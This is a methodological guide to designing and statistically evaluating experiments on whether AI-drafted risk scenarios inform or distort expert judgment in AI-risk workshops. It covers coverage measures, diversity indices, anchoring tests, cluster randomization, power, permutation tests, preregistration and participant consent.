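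Comparing two lists of risks means deciding whether entries such as "hackers stop bank transfers" and "AI-assisted intrusion causes payment outage" are the same risk. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) compared machine-generated risks of a companion chatbot with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had named in eight workshops. For each of the 244, software picked out the five machine-generated risks closest in meaning. The researchers then checked the pairs by hand and found a match for 108 of the practitioners' risks, or 44 percent. Workshop organizers can likewise have software propose matches and people decide.

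Zhou and colleagues evaluated only the risks that matched a reference list, so a risk that only the machine had found could not earn a score. In a workshop looking for neglected harms, such a risk might be the most valuable result. Organizers should therefore save every entry that matches nothing on the list and ask the specialists afterwards which ones belong on it.

Total coverage can also hide a drop in the number of risks found outside the pack. Suppose the pack contains 12 of the 40 reference risks. A table with the pack names 10 of those 12 and 5 of the other 28, for a coverage of 38 percent. A no-draft table names 5 of the 12 and 9 of the 28, for 35 percent. The table with the pack has slightly higher coverage, but it found little more than half as many of the risks that the pack left out.

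### Planted gaps

Some of the 28 missing risks will be so obscure that no table would name them anyway. For a sharper test, organizers can choose a few well-known risks from the reference list, make sure that none of the drafts mentions them, and count how many tables name them. These omitted risks correspond to the missing branches in the fault-tree experiments.

Suppose the organizers of the invented workshop leave four known risks out of the pack and give it to four of the eight tables. Each group of four tables has 16 chances to name an omitted risk. The tables without the pack name 8 (50 percent), and the tables with it name 4 (25 percent). Coverage of the omitted risks is therefore 25 percentage points lower with the pack.

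That would be a large effect but weak evidence. Even if the 16 chances were independent, a gap of this size in either direction would occur by luck about 27 percent of the time. They aren't fully independent, because one well-informed nurse could name two of the four risks at her table.

A risk that every table or no table names can't reveal a difference, so organizers should test candidate risks on unaided groups of colleagues and pick those that about half the groups mention. Two of the four risks could be close to the pack's subjects, such as another kind of cyberattack, and two could be far from them, such as the loss of skills among hospital staff. If tables with the pack miss only the distant risks, idea fixation is the more likely explanation. If they miss both kinds, they may have assumed that the pack was complete.

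In this agenda the experts write their own lists before they see the pack, so the pack can't prevent anyone from naming a risk at 9:10. It can still discourage them from adding risks after they read it, or push a risk out of the final ten. Organizers should therefore count the omitted risks twice, in the combined lists at 10:10 and in the final choices. Suppose both groups of tables have nine of the 16 omitted risks at 10:10, and the no-draft tables end with eight while the tables with drafts end with four. Most of the loss then happened after the pack arrived, and more time for private writing wouldn't have prevented it.

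The omitted risks are real, and the workshop shouldn't leave them out just to make a measurement. When the whole room compares results at 11:55, the organizers can reveal all four and ask whether any belonged among the ten. If experts who had the pack say yes, that would strengthen the evidence of distortion.

### Why the number of risks says little

Recording what the drafts changed takes more than counting the risks on each list. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave 11 teams of young chatbot users a starting list of risks and had them work through a Futures Wheel, an exercise in which participants consider what happens next. The five teams that started from the practitioners' risks came up with an average of 15.6 risks of their own, compared with 21.1 for the six that started from machine-generated risks.

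Both groups named 5.2 immediate consequences per team, so the whole difference in the totals came from the later rounds of the wheel. Teams with the machine's list named more socioeconomic and environmental risks (5.6 against 2.4) and more failures of the AI system itself (3.5 against none), but slightly fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 against 1.5). The machine's list may therefore have widened their search. But the researchers did not compare the quality of the two groups' risks, and every team started with a list, so the experiment can't show whether either list was better than none.

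A longer list may also be no better than a shorter one. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, student teams with late access to AI submitted more proposals than teams without AI but did not score detectably higher. A bonus of 0.1 points per proposal would have put them significantly ahead. An organizer who judges a workshop by the number of risks it lists is unintentionally giving a similar bonus.

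Counts also depend on how people split their ideas. One table may write "cyberattack on banks" while another lists attacks on three banks separately. Before anyone counts, someone who doesn't know which tables had the pack should merge duplicates in every list by the same rule.

### Range within a table and across the room

Organizers can also apply the diversity index that Fröhling and colleagues used for machine-generated risks to a workshop table's list. The index is 0 when every risk falls into one category and 1 when the risks are spread evenly across all categories. Suppose the organizers sort risks into four causes: attack, accident, misuse and gradual dependence. A list of eight attacks and two accidents has an entropy of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or 0.50. Dividing by ln 4 (1.39), the maximum for four categories, gives an index of 0.36.

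The next table uses invented numbers to compare four tables without the pack and four with it.

| Lists | Attack | Accident | Misuse | Dependence | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-draft table A | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| No-draft table B | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.36 |
| No-draft table C | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.36 |
| No-draft table D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.36 |
| All no-draft tables together | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
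| Each table with the pack | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| All tables with the pack together | 20 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.88 |

Without the pack, each table pursues its own interest, so its list is narrow, but the four lists together cover everything evenly. The pack gives each table the same mix of ideas, so each list becomes more varied while the lists become more alike. Organizers need two figures to record both changes. The average index per table rises from 0.36 to 0.88, and the index for the pooled lists falls from 1.00 to 0.88.

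AI-written scenarios can widen the range of subjects for people who would otherwise think of only one or two. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2026), people who hadn't read AI-generated stories put 79.1 percent of their answers under privacy and well-being. The paper's 2025 version reports entropy, which is the index before division by its maximum, over 17 types of harm. Entropy was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 when participants also discussed them. With natural logarithms, entropy over 17 categories can't exceed 2.83, so these figures must use base 2. Dividing them by the base-2 maximum of 4.09 gives 0.57, 0.72 and 0.91, which organizers can compare more easily with other studies.

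An even spread isn't necessarily correct. If attacks make up most of the danger, a good list will contain mostly attacks, and a table could raise its index by adding far-fetched accidents.

Counting by category also treats ten versions of one attack the same as ten different attacks in the same category. Organizers can tell these apart with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for texts that mean nearly the same and usually close to 0 for unrelated ones. Across the five sets of human ideas that Terwiesch and colleagues analyzed, the average similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. There is no set value below which a list counts as diverse, so organizers should compare only lists from the same task, using the same embedding software.

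Similarity within a table is the average similarity score over all pairs of risks on its list. For similarity between two tables, it is better to find each risk's closest match on the other list and average those scores than to average over all pairs with one risk from each list, because the all-pairs average barely changes when tables copy. Suppose two tables name the same ten unrelated risks, with identical risks scoring 1 and all other pairs scoring 0.2. The closest-match average is 1. The all-pairs average is 0.28, because only 10 of the 100 pairs are identical, and it would be 0.20 if the lists had nothing in common.

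An average across pairs can also hide clusters. A list of five cyberattacks and five versions of lost hospital skills looks varied because 25 of its 45 pairs combine unrelated risks. Terwiesch and colleagues also used a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the ideas with the shortest set of links, and measured the average link length. On this list, eight of the nine links would be short. All their measures showed that AI ideas were less diverse in their data, but the results may well differ between measures with ten risks per table.

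### Tracing the drafts' words

Organizers can also check whether sentences from the drafts appear in what the tables write. Huang and colleagues divided the assistant's answers into 8,603 pieces, roughly one idea each, and compared every sentence in them with every sentence of the team's final document. Their similarity score is higher when two sentences share more two- and three-character strings, and rare strings count for more. They treated a piece as used if any of its sentences scored at least 0.35, and as copied nearly word for word if any scored at least 0.70.

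Two teams with the same task may use similar phrases by coincidence. To measure how often, the researchers compared each piece with the documents of other teams that had worked on the same task but had never seen the piece. At a threshold of 0.35, only 0.4 percent of these comparisons produced a match, whereas 16.4 percent of pieces matched their own team's document. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raised the share of pieces that matched their own team's document to 21.1 percent but nearly tripled the false matches. Embeddings can recognize paraphrases, but the researchers found fewer matches with them (11.6 percent) at the same rate of false matches.

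Those thresholds suit Chinese text, so organizers who work in another language have to find their own. No-draft tables make this easier, because the participants at them have never seen the pack. If 5 percent of their sentences match it and 30 percent of the sentences at the other tables do, roughly 25 percentage points of the overlap at those other tables probably come from the pack. The method works for scenario descriptions and recommendations, but a four-word list entry is too short for it.

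Copied wording doesn't prove that a draft distorted an expert's judgment. She may have put the payment-system attack on her private list at 9:10 and later borrowed a sentence from the draft because it was clearer than her own. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, among teams with the same schedule of access to the assistant, experts gave higher ratings to documents with more of its text. The teams chose how much to copy, so this doesn't show that copying helped. A draft can also shift an expert's judgment without leaving any copied wording, as when her estimate drifts from 10 to 18 percent.

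Organizers can use the private lists to label every risk on a table's list by where it first appeared: on a private list, in the pack, in both or in neither. They can then compare the share of risks selected from each origin. Suppose a table has 30 risks from its private lists and 10 that came only from the pack, and it selects six of the 30 and four of the 10. It has kept 20 percent of its own risks and 40 percent of the pack's. The pack's risks may have been better, or the experts may have examined them less closely. Ratings by people who don't know where the risks came from can help organizers decide which explanation is more likely.

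### Changes in estimates, spread and confidence

For estimates, organizers should keep the results of all three private votes, taken at 9:30, right after the reading and at 11:30. Tables without a draft should vote at the same times, since people also change their minds just from answering the same question again.

If the organizers have removed all probabilities from the pack, they can't use the anchoring index, which requires two versions of a draft with different numbers, or weight of advice, which requires a number for experts to move toward. They can instead calculate each expert's change in log-odds and compare the median change at tables with and without the pack.

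A median can change little while the estimates behind it move closer together. Suppose the six experts at one table first give the payment-system attack 2, 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40 percent, and later 10, 12, 15, 18, 20 and 25 percent. The median rises only from 12.5 to 16.5 percent, but the interquartile range, here the distance between the middle value of the lower half and that of the upper half, shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8. If the spread shrinks much less at no-draft tables, the pack has probably made the experts' estimates more alike. Their new agreement could still be justified, for instance if they learned about the banks' shared supplier from a draft.

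At each vote, organizers should also ask experts how sure they are, on a scale from 0 to 10. Rising confidence is a warning sign when nobody can name a new fact that supports it. On the final form, experts can tick what changed their estimate, with options such as a fact in the pack, a colleague's argument or nothing in particular. The answers will be incomplete, because people don't always notice what influenced them, but they give the organizers specific claims to check.

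If the first rating form includes the risks that the organizers left out of the pack, every table will learn about them. Those risks can go on the final form, after the tables have chosen. If experts who had the pack rate them lower than experts who didn't, the omission may have affected their estimates as well as their lists.

| Product | What to record | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
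| List of risks | Private, combined and final lists | Coverage of the reference list and of the planted gaps | Ignores good risks that are on neither |
| Range of the list | Category and text of every entry | Diversity index and closest-match similarity, by table and for the room | An even spread may be wrong |
| Shortlist or ranking | First source of every candidate, and the final choices | Survival rate by source | The drafts' risks may deserve to win |
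| Estimates | Three private votes, with confidence | Changes in median log-odds, spread and confidence, compared with no-draft tables | Mixes learning with distortion |
| Scenario descriptions | Final text and the saved pack | Share of sentences that match the pack | Misses influence that leaves no shared wording |
| Recommendations | Final text and the risk each one addresses | Share that address risks found only in the pack, and blind ratings of quality | Raters often disagree |

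### Who should sort and rate the results

Sorting risks into categories is fairly mechanical, but two people should still do it separately. The share of entries on which they agree can flatter them, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 80 percent of entries. If they would agree on half by chance, kappa is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.60. But in a workshop whose pack is full of cyberattacks, each coder might label 80 percent of the entries "attack" and the rest "other". They would then agree on 68 percent by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and the same 80 percent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.38.

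A language model can do much of the sorting if people check a sample. Huang and colleagues had one classify the students' requests after removing all signs of which team had made them. A second blind coding of 200 requests agreed in 87 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.82. Agreement among several models is only limited evidence that their labels are correct. When Fröhling and colleagues had three models label consequences as risks or benefits, the models agreed with one another more closely than the human coders did (0.91 against 0.73 on a similar measure), but each still disagreed with the human majority on some items.

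Judging whether a risk is plausible, important or new is harder, so organizers should recruit outside experts to do it. The experts should see entries from all the tables in random order, without knowing which tables had the pack. Polished phrases could reveal this, so someone should first rewrite all the entries in one plain style and check that their meaning hasn't changed.

Expert raters won't agree very well. Huang and colleagues' four raters had five to ten years of industry experience, and the reliability of their average rating was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the standard formula for adding raters, a panel would need about 20 such raters to reach 0.8. This disagreement doesn't favor either group when the raters are blind, but it makes a real difference harder to detect. Organizers can partly compensate by comparing averages over many entries instead of single entries.

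A panel of language models can score consistently and still miss an effect that experts detect. Huang and colleagues' ten models reached a reliability of 0.91, and their scores for the teams had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts', but they missed the effect of timing. The experts rated early access 0.59 standard deviations above late access, while the models rated it 0.08 below. The two panels' scores for how well a proposal suited the task had a correlation of only 0.13. Leaving out the models from the company that made the students' assistant did not change the results.

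Nobody can rule out that the models were right and the experts wrong, because creative proposals have no answer key and the experts' result could be partly luck. But the gap remained whichever of the four experts the researchers left out, so it didn't depend on a single eccentric rater. About a sixth of the disagreement came from the number of proposals, which the models penalized less than the experts did. A model that judges risk lists might similarly reward a table for copying the pack at length.

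The raters also need to know the subject, and organizers should report their scores separately for each subject. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, compared teams with and without AI help in ten workshops with 54 participants. AI improved the teams' assessments of a companion chatbot but made little difference to their assessments of a system that allocates donated kidneys. A single average over both subjects would have hidden that difference. In the invented workshop, an average over all 12 drafts could hide that a pack helps with cyberattacks but not with hospitals.

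## Comparing tables with and without the drafts

Suppose the experts in the invented workshop raise their median estimate for the payment-system attack from 10 percent at 9:30 to 18 percent at 11:30. The pack may have caused the rise, but so could the bank supervisor's remarks, tiredness or two hours of thinking about attacks. Tang and colleagues had the same problem with RiskLens. Their participants drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used the tool, and then revised the diagram if they felt their approach had changed. They might also have revised it if they had spent the same time talking to a colleague.

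For a fair test, organizers need a second group to go through the same morning with one thing changed, and what they can learn depends on which thing they change.

### A group without drafts

In the simplest comparison, four tables receive the pack of drafts at 10:20 and the other four do not. If experts' judgments change more at the tables with the pack, the difference includes the effect of the discussion the pack starts.

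The no-draft tables need something to do while the others read. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots change political views, the comparison group talked to a chatbot about travel. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) had two comparison groups, one that watched an irrelevant video and one that reflected on the topic without AI. An organizer can use an irrelevant task to measure the pack's effect compared with no preparation, or private reflection to find out whether reading the pack is a better use of 25 minutes than thinking about the topic. Organizers usually want to know the second.

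Medical researchers have long run trials that assign whole groups, or clusters, to a treatment. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, advise recruiting people before drawing lots. In a workshop, that means seating all 48 experts before drawing lots for which tables get the pack. Otherwise an organizer who likes the pack might unintentionally put the liveliest people at those tables.

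They also point out that leaks between groups make a treatment's effect look smaller. The agenda limits these leaks because the coffee break comes before participants read the drafts. Separate rooms would limit them further.

To separate learning from distortion, the organizers also have to vary the drafts themselves.

### Changing one part of the drafts

Organizers can give tables two packs of drafts that each omit a different topic. Pack A could include a draft about hospital staff losing skills but none about liability for accidents, and pack B the reverse. The other 11 drafts are the same. Suppose all four tables with pack A put hospital skills among their ten risks but only one table with pack B does, and the reverse is true for liability. The tables' choices then depend heavily on what the organizers happened to include.

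When the experts see the other pack, the organizers can ask whether they already knew of the missing risk. If an expert knew of it, its absence from her pack probably distorted her choice, whereas an expert who had never heard of it would have learned something from a draft that included it. Without a no-draft group, this design can't show whether leaving a risk out of a pack makes people less likely to name it than having no pack at all.

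To compare two arbitrary figures, the organizers can give half the experts at each table a payment-system draft with a figure of 5 percent and the other half one with 40 percent. The experts have to vote privately before anyone speaks, because they will discover the difference as soon as two of them compare pages.

The organizers can find out how much of the gap comes from trust in the model by telling a random half of the readers that a computer picked the figure by chance. Suppose the estimates of readers shown the high figure and readers shown the low one differ by 14 points when they think the figure is the model's forecast, and by 6 when they think it is random. Then 6 points of the gap are distortion and the other 8 come from trust in the model. Whether that trust is excessive depends on the model's forecasting record.

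**Labels.** AI drafts may influence experts because a machine wrote them, or because any drafts would. To separate these effects, the organizers can have a consultant write a second set on the same subjects and at the same length, then label each set as human work for some readers and AI work for others. Comparing tables that had the consultant's drafts with tables that had none shows the effect of having drafts at all. Comparing the same text under two labels shows the effect of believing that a machine wrote it, and comparing the two texts under one label shows the effect of the machine's writing.

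Experts' opinions of a draft are a poor guide to how much it influences them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of the same advice when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not affect their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice. The organizers should therefore record both what experts think of the drafts and how far their estimates move.

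| What differs between groups | What the comparison measures | Learning or distortion? |
|---|---|---|
| Pack or no pack | Everything the pack does, including the talk it starts | Both together |
| Two packs with different omissions | How far choices depend on what the organizers included | Distortion, if the experts already knew of the missing risk |
| High or low number | The pull of the number | Distortion, if the experts know it is arbitrary |
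| Same text, labeled as AI or human | The effect of believing that a machine wrote it | Distortion, unless the supposed author's record justifies the difference |
| AI or human text, same label | Differences in content and style | Both together |

### When nobody knows the right answer

These designs can show that experts responded to something that carried no information, but not whether they responded by the right amount to useful information. Suppose a draft that explains the banks' shared supplier raises estimates by 6 points more than a version without the explanation. The experts had a good reason to raise their estimates, but the right increase might have been 2 points, or 15. Determining it would require knowing the true probability of the attack.

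*DeliberationBench* uses earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public studied a question and discussed it at length, as a substitute for the truth. It checks whether people's views change after a chat with an AI in the same way that the poll participants' views did. An organizer could similarly ask a small panel to spend a whole day on three of the 12 events, with evidence on both sides and no drafts. If the workshop's experts move in the same direction after reading the pack as the panel did after its day of study, that is some evidence of learning. But the test depends on the quality of the panel's judgment, and a panel that draws on the same reports as the language model may make the same mistakes.

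Questions whose answers will be known soon are a useful addition. If the pack makes experts worse at predicting next year's bank outages, the organizers have a reason to distrust its effect on the five-year estimates too.

### How large an effect one workshop can detect

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of *n* independent people each, the smallest effect that meets both standards is about

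2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*) standard deviations

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 percent threshold, and 0.84, for the 80 percent.

Answers from experts who have talked at the same table aren't independent. If their correlation is 0.2, the correlation formula in the section on discussion gives the six experts at a table the weight of 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 3 independent experts. The 24 experts in each group therefore count as 12, and the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 12), or about 1.1 standard deviations.

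Even that figure is optimistic, because the formula assumes many clusters. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* warns that it underestimates the sample needed when there are few. With the correction for eight tables, the figure is about 1.4. A common rule of thumb is to add one cluster to each group, which would bring the total to ten tables and lower the corrected figure to about 1.2.

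If experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the smallest shift the test can reliably detect is 11 to 14 points. The test would miss a true shift of five points more than four times in five. When it did detect that shift, the measured shift would usually be around 10 points or more, so the organizers would report an effect twice its real size.

Assigning individuals instead of tables to read the drafts can make the comparison much better. At 10:20, three of the six experts at each table read the pack while the other three write down their own reasons for and against each event. All six vote privately, and then the two halves swap tasks before the discussion continues. Each table supplies both groups equally, so opinions its members share largely cancel out when the groups are compared. Hemming and Taljaard likewise recommend assigning the smallest units possible.

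Adjusting for the experts' first private ratings makes the test more sensitive still, because those ratings explain much of the variation between experts that is unrelated to the pack. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.7, the adjustment multiplies the smallest detectable effect by √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71.

| Test | Independent people per group, or the equivalent | Smallest detectable effect |
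|---|---|---|
| Four tables against four, after discussion | 12 | 1.1 SD (1.4 with the correction) |
| Individuals, before discussion | 24 | 0.8 SD |
| The same, adjusted for first estimates | 47 | 0.6 SD |
| The same, pooled over four workshops | 188 | 0.3 SD |

The lower rows measure only how reading the drafts changes private estimates, not the effects on table lists or the errors that spread through discussion. The swap also adds about 25 minutes to the morning.

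Asking each expert more questions does not make up for having too few experts. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists each judge whether 33 findings were present in 40 X-rays of dogs, which produced more than 25,000 judgments. The researchers still estimated only about a 60 percent chance of detecting the difference they had planned for, because the comparison was between 19 people.

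Hemming and Taljaard consider a crossover the most efficient design when the number of tables is fixed. Four tables would discuss finance with a pack and hospitals without one, and the other four would do the opposite. But they advise against crossovers when the first treatment may have lasting effects. An expert who has spent an hour with drafts about cyberattacks on banks may well then think of cyberattacks on hospitals.

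### Seventy ways to assign eight tables

With so few tables, organizers can use a permutation test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed and avoids most statistical assumptions. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* notes that such tests are exact at any sample size, while standard methods can be biased with as many as seven clusters per group.

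There are 70 ways to choose four tables out of eight. Suppose the median estimates rise by 12, 9, 7 and 4 points at the tables with the pack, and by 5, 3, 3 and 1 at the no-draft tables. The averages are 8 and 3, a difference of five points. The organizers then calculate the difference for each of the other 69 splits. Only swapping the 4 and the 5 gives a larger difference in favor of the pack. Counting the mirror images of that split and the real one, 4 of the 70 splits are at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is therefore 4 ÷ 70, or 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

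The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 70, or 0.029, and the next is 0.057. The result is therefore significant only if the real split is the most extreme one. In this example, one table out of order kept the result from being significant.

Six tables would be too few. There are only 20ways to assign three tables to work with the drafts and three without, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. This is why Hemming and Taljaard give eight clusters as the minimum.

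Trying to make the two groups more alike can backfire for the same reason. If the organizers match the tables in four pairs and toss a coin for each pair, there are only 16 possible assignments, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.125. A trial protocol from Uganda, *School-Based Sexual and Reproductive Health Services for Prevention of Adolescent Pregnancy*, therefore gives six matched pairs as the minimum. Sorting the tables into two blocks of four and giving the pack to two tables in each block allows 36 assignments and a smallest p-value of 0.056. With eight tables, it is better to spread the bankers and nurses evenly across all of them and then pick any four tables at random to get the pack.

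### Whether the first estimate spoils the test

The first private ratings make the test more sensitive, but they may weaken the effect it is meant to measure. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, eleven radiologists saw the AI's opinion together with the X-ray, while the other eight had to answer before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it in 71 percent of cases and the second in 65 percent. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, seeing the AI's opinion immediately raised accuracy slightly when the AI was right (96 against 94 percent) and lowered it when the AI was wrong (62 against 66 percent).

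The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI. If experts in a workshop also stick to the answers they gave before reading the pack, the organizers might find that it has little effect, even though it would have had more if the experts had read it first. The test would then understate the danger of emailing a pack a week ahead.

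Seeing advice first can also push people away from it. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies comparing people who made their own estimate before getting advice with people who got the advice first. When the advice was a typical guess, fewer of those who saw it first ended up close to it. They treated it as a starting point and moved away. *Some Advice on Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which 1,232 people guessed ages from photographs. Some of the advice was extreme, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20, and it pulled people more strongly when they hadn't guessed first. Making an estimate first may therefore protect experts from an extreme figure in a draft and make them more receptive to a sensible one.

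Organizers can test this by asking only half the participants, chosen at random, for a first estimate. They also choose at random who gets the pack, which creates four groups. Researchers call this a Solomon four-group design. The table shows invented final estimates.

| | With the pack | Without the pack | Effect of the pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 16% | 12% | 4 points |
| No first estimate | 20% | 12% | 8 points |

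Here, asking for a first estimate halves the pack's effect. If the effect were the same in both rows, the organizers could ask for first estimates without worrying that doing so changes the effect.

Evidence from such designs is thin. In *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011) found only ten suitable studies, all on health or behavior, and could not draw a firm conclusion. Two of the studies had opposite results. In one, a health education program raised attendance at cancer screening by 6 percentage points among women interviewed beforehand and by 13 among women who weren't, though the difference between these effects was not significant in the researchers' own test. In the other, a Norwegian study of sex education, condom use after six months was 19 points higher with training among students who had filled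 in an earlier questionnaire, but 9 points lower among those who hadn't. After a year, the difference was no longer significant.

One workshop is far too small for this design. With 12 independent people in each of the four groups, the pack's effect would have to differ between the two rows by about 1.6 standard deviations to be detected reliably, and four workshops would lower that only to 0.8. A smaller version asks every expert for first ratings of six of the 12 events, chosen at random for each person. The organizers can then compare how each expert rates events she has and hasn't rated before. This comparison would miss any general effect of making estimates at all.

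Another remedy is to leave a longer gap between the two estimates so that experts can forget their first answers. The gap was two weeks in the study by Rosbach and colleagues. For a workshop, a gap that long would mean collecting the first ratings online.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

In the example with eight tables, the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.057, while a standard t-test on the same numbers gives about 0.04. Only the t-test result is below the usual 0.05 threshold, so an organizer who runs both tests can report that one and announce a significant effect, and a skeptic can cite the permutation test to say there was none.

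Such choices multiply quickly. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) counted 2,430 ways to test whether language models are subject to anchoring, which could lead to different conclusions. The count combines nine models, three kinds of prompt, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. In the invented workshop, two scales, two outlier rules, three votes and three measures make 36 analyses. If these were independent, each was tested at the 5 percent level and the pack had no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84 percent. The analyses overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

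The organizers' written plan should therefore name one main measure, the vote it comes from, the scale, the rule for extreme answers and the statistical test. If they want others to trust the result, they can post the plan in a public registry.

Researchers can register a trial without revealing the planted material. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), which appears to be the registration for Qazi and colleagues' trial with planted errors, said publicly that some of the AI's recommendations would contain flaws, with the details in a field marked as hidden. The researchers registered the trial four weeks before it was due to start. They named the main outcome and planned for 25 doctors per group, which they expected to be enough to detect a difference of 8 percentage points.

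### Consent, debriefing and the real decision

Experts who come to advise on a real decision haven't agreed to be test subjects. The invitation should tell them that the organizers are studying how workshop materials affect judgment, that people will receive different versions, and that some versions may have gaps or arbitrary figures. Organizers can wait until the end to say which ones. Experts should be able to withdraw their answers from the study and still take part in the workshop. This notice may make them read more carefully than usual, so the measured effect could be somewhat too small. Organizers who plan to publish the results will generally also need approval from an ethics board, as *Trust or Verify?* did.

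Planted factual errors don't belong in a workshop that informs a real decision. A false statement about banking law, for example, may end up in someone's notes and then in a policy paper. Deliberately leaving out a scenario does less harm because the scenario is easy to restore.

Telling experts at noon that the 40 percent was arbitrary may not restore their earlier judgment. The participants in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment watched the number come up on a wheel, and it still influenced them. The organizers can limit planted numbers to one or two extra drafts about events that play no part in the decision. If they need to test an event that does matter to the decision, they should base the official estimate on experts who saw no number.

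*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about AI health advice, is a good model for the debriefing. The researchers explained the study's purpose and design, gave every participant the risk information from all the versions, and warned that no professional had validated the example scenarios. Every expert in a workshop should likewise leave with the complete pack and a list of what the organizers changed.

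Revealing the omitted scenarios at 11:55 helps the decision only if the tables can still change their choices. The organizers can save the measured results for the study, hand the full pack to all eight tables, and use the first 15 minutes of the final session to revise the ten chosen risks, basing the decision on the revised choices. Late ideas are easy to pass over, so a facilitator should present each omitted risk separately and ask whether it belongs among the ten. If there is no time for this, the organizers shouldn't omit any risk they consider important.

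### A test for a single table

An organizer with one table of six can't have a no-draft group. Comparing a table that has the pack with one that doesn't, on a different day, wouldn't help much either. A commentary on an exercise trial, *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, explains that with only one group per treatment, nobody can separate the treatment's effect from the group's.

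But the organizer can randomize the drafts instead of the people:

1. All six experts privately rate the 12 events.
2. The organizer draws six of the 12 drafts by lot, and the experts read only those.
3. They privately rate all 12 events again, before any discussion.
4. They receive the other six drafts, and the workshop continues as usual.

Tiredness and answering twice should affect both sets of events equally. Suppose the median changes are 9, 6, 5, 4, 4 and 2 points for the events with drafts, and 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and −1 for those without. The averages are 5 and 1, so the drafts added about four points. There are 924 ways to choose six events out of 12, and only 6 give a difference at least this large in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.006.

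The test takes perhaps 15 minutes more than an ordinary session with private ratings before and after. Its result applies to these six people and may not hold for another table. If a draft about one event, such as a cyberattack, also raises the estimate for a related event that the experts haven't read about, the difference between the two sets will understate the effect. To look for distortion, the organizer can again ask the experts what changed their estimates and check the facts they name.

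### The missing trial

A search in December 2026 found no trial that gave AI-drafted scenarios of AI risk to some expert groups but not others, though two studies come close.

Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with and without AI. The AI answered requests and offered hints during the session, which is quite different from giving teams a finished pack of drafts, and fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it. For the companion chatbot, teams with AI listed 242 benefits, risks and remedies, compared with 163 for teams without it, and raters found the AI teams' risks more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5).

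Many of these differences have reported p-values below 0.001, but the design can't support such confidence. There seems to have been only one workshop for each combination of product, method and AI access. The chatbot comparison would therefore rest on three workshops with AI and three without, and a permutation test on six workshops can't give a p-value below 0.10. Govers and colleagues describe a statistical model that includes the method and the use of AI but not the workshop, so it appears to treat ideas from one lively team as independent evidence.

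Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing a pack, because they gave teams a written list of risks, from practitioners or from a machine, before the work began. But the participants weren't experts, and no team worked without a list. The researchers also didn't vary the stated author separately from the real one, so they couldn't separate the effect of a machine's text from the effect of knowing its source.

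Results from the general public may not apply to experts. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions anchored crowd workers' answers to questions of judgment, but it left open whether people who know the subject would resist better.

The missing trial is feasible. It would need about 21 tables with the pack and 21 without to detect an effect of half a standard deviation on answers after discussion, assuming six experts per table and a correlation of 0.2 between answers at the same table. Those 252 experts would fill five to six workshops of the size in the invented example. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* studied 391 groups of three, recruited from the public online. Experts on AI risk are much harder to recruit, so the trial would most likely require several organizers to use the same pack, rating form and registered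 analysis, and pool their results.
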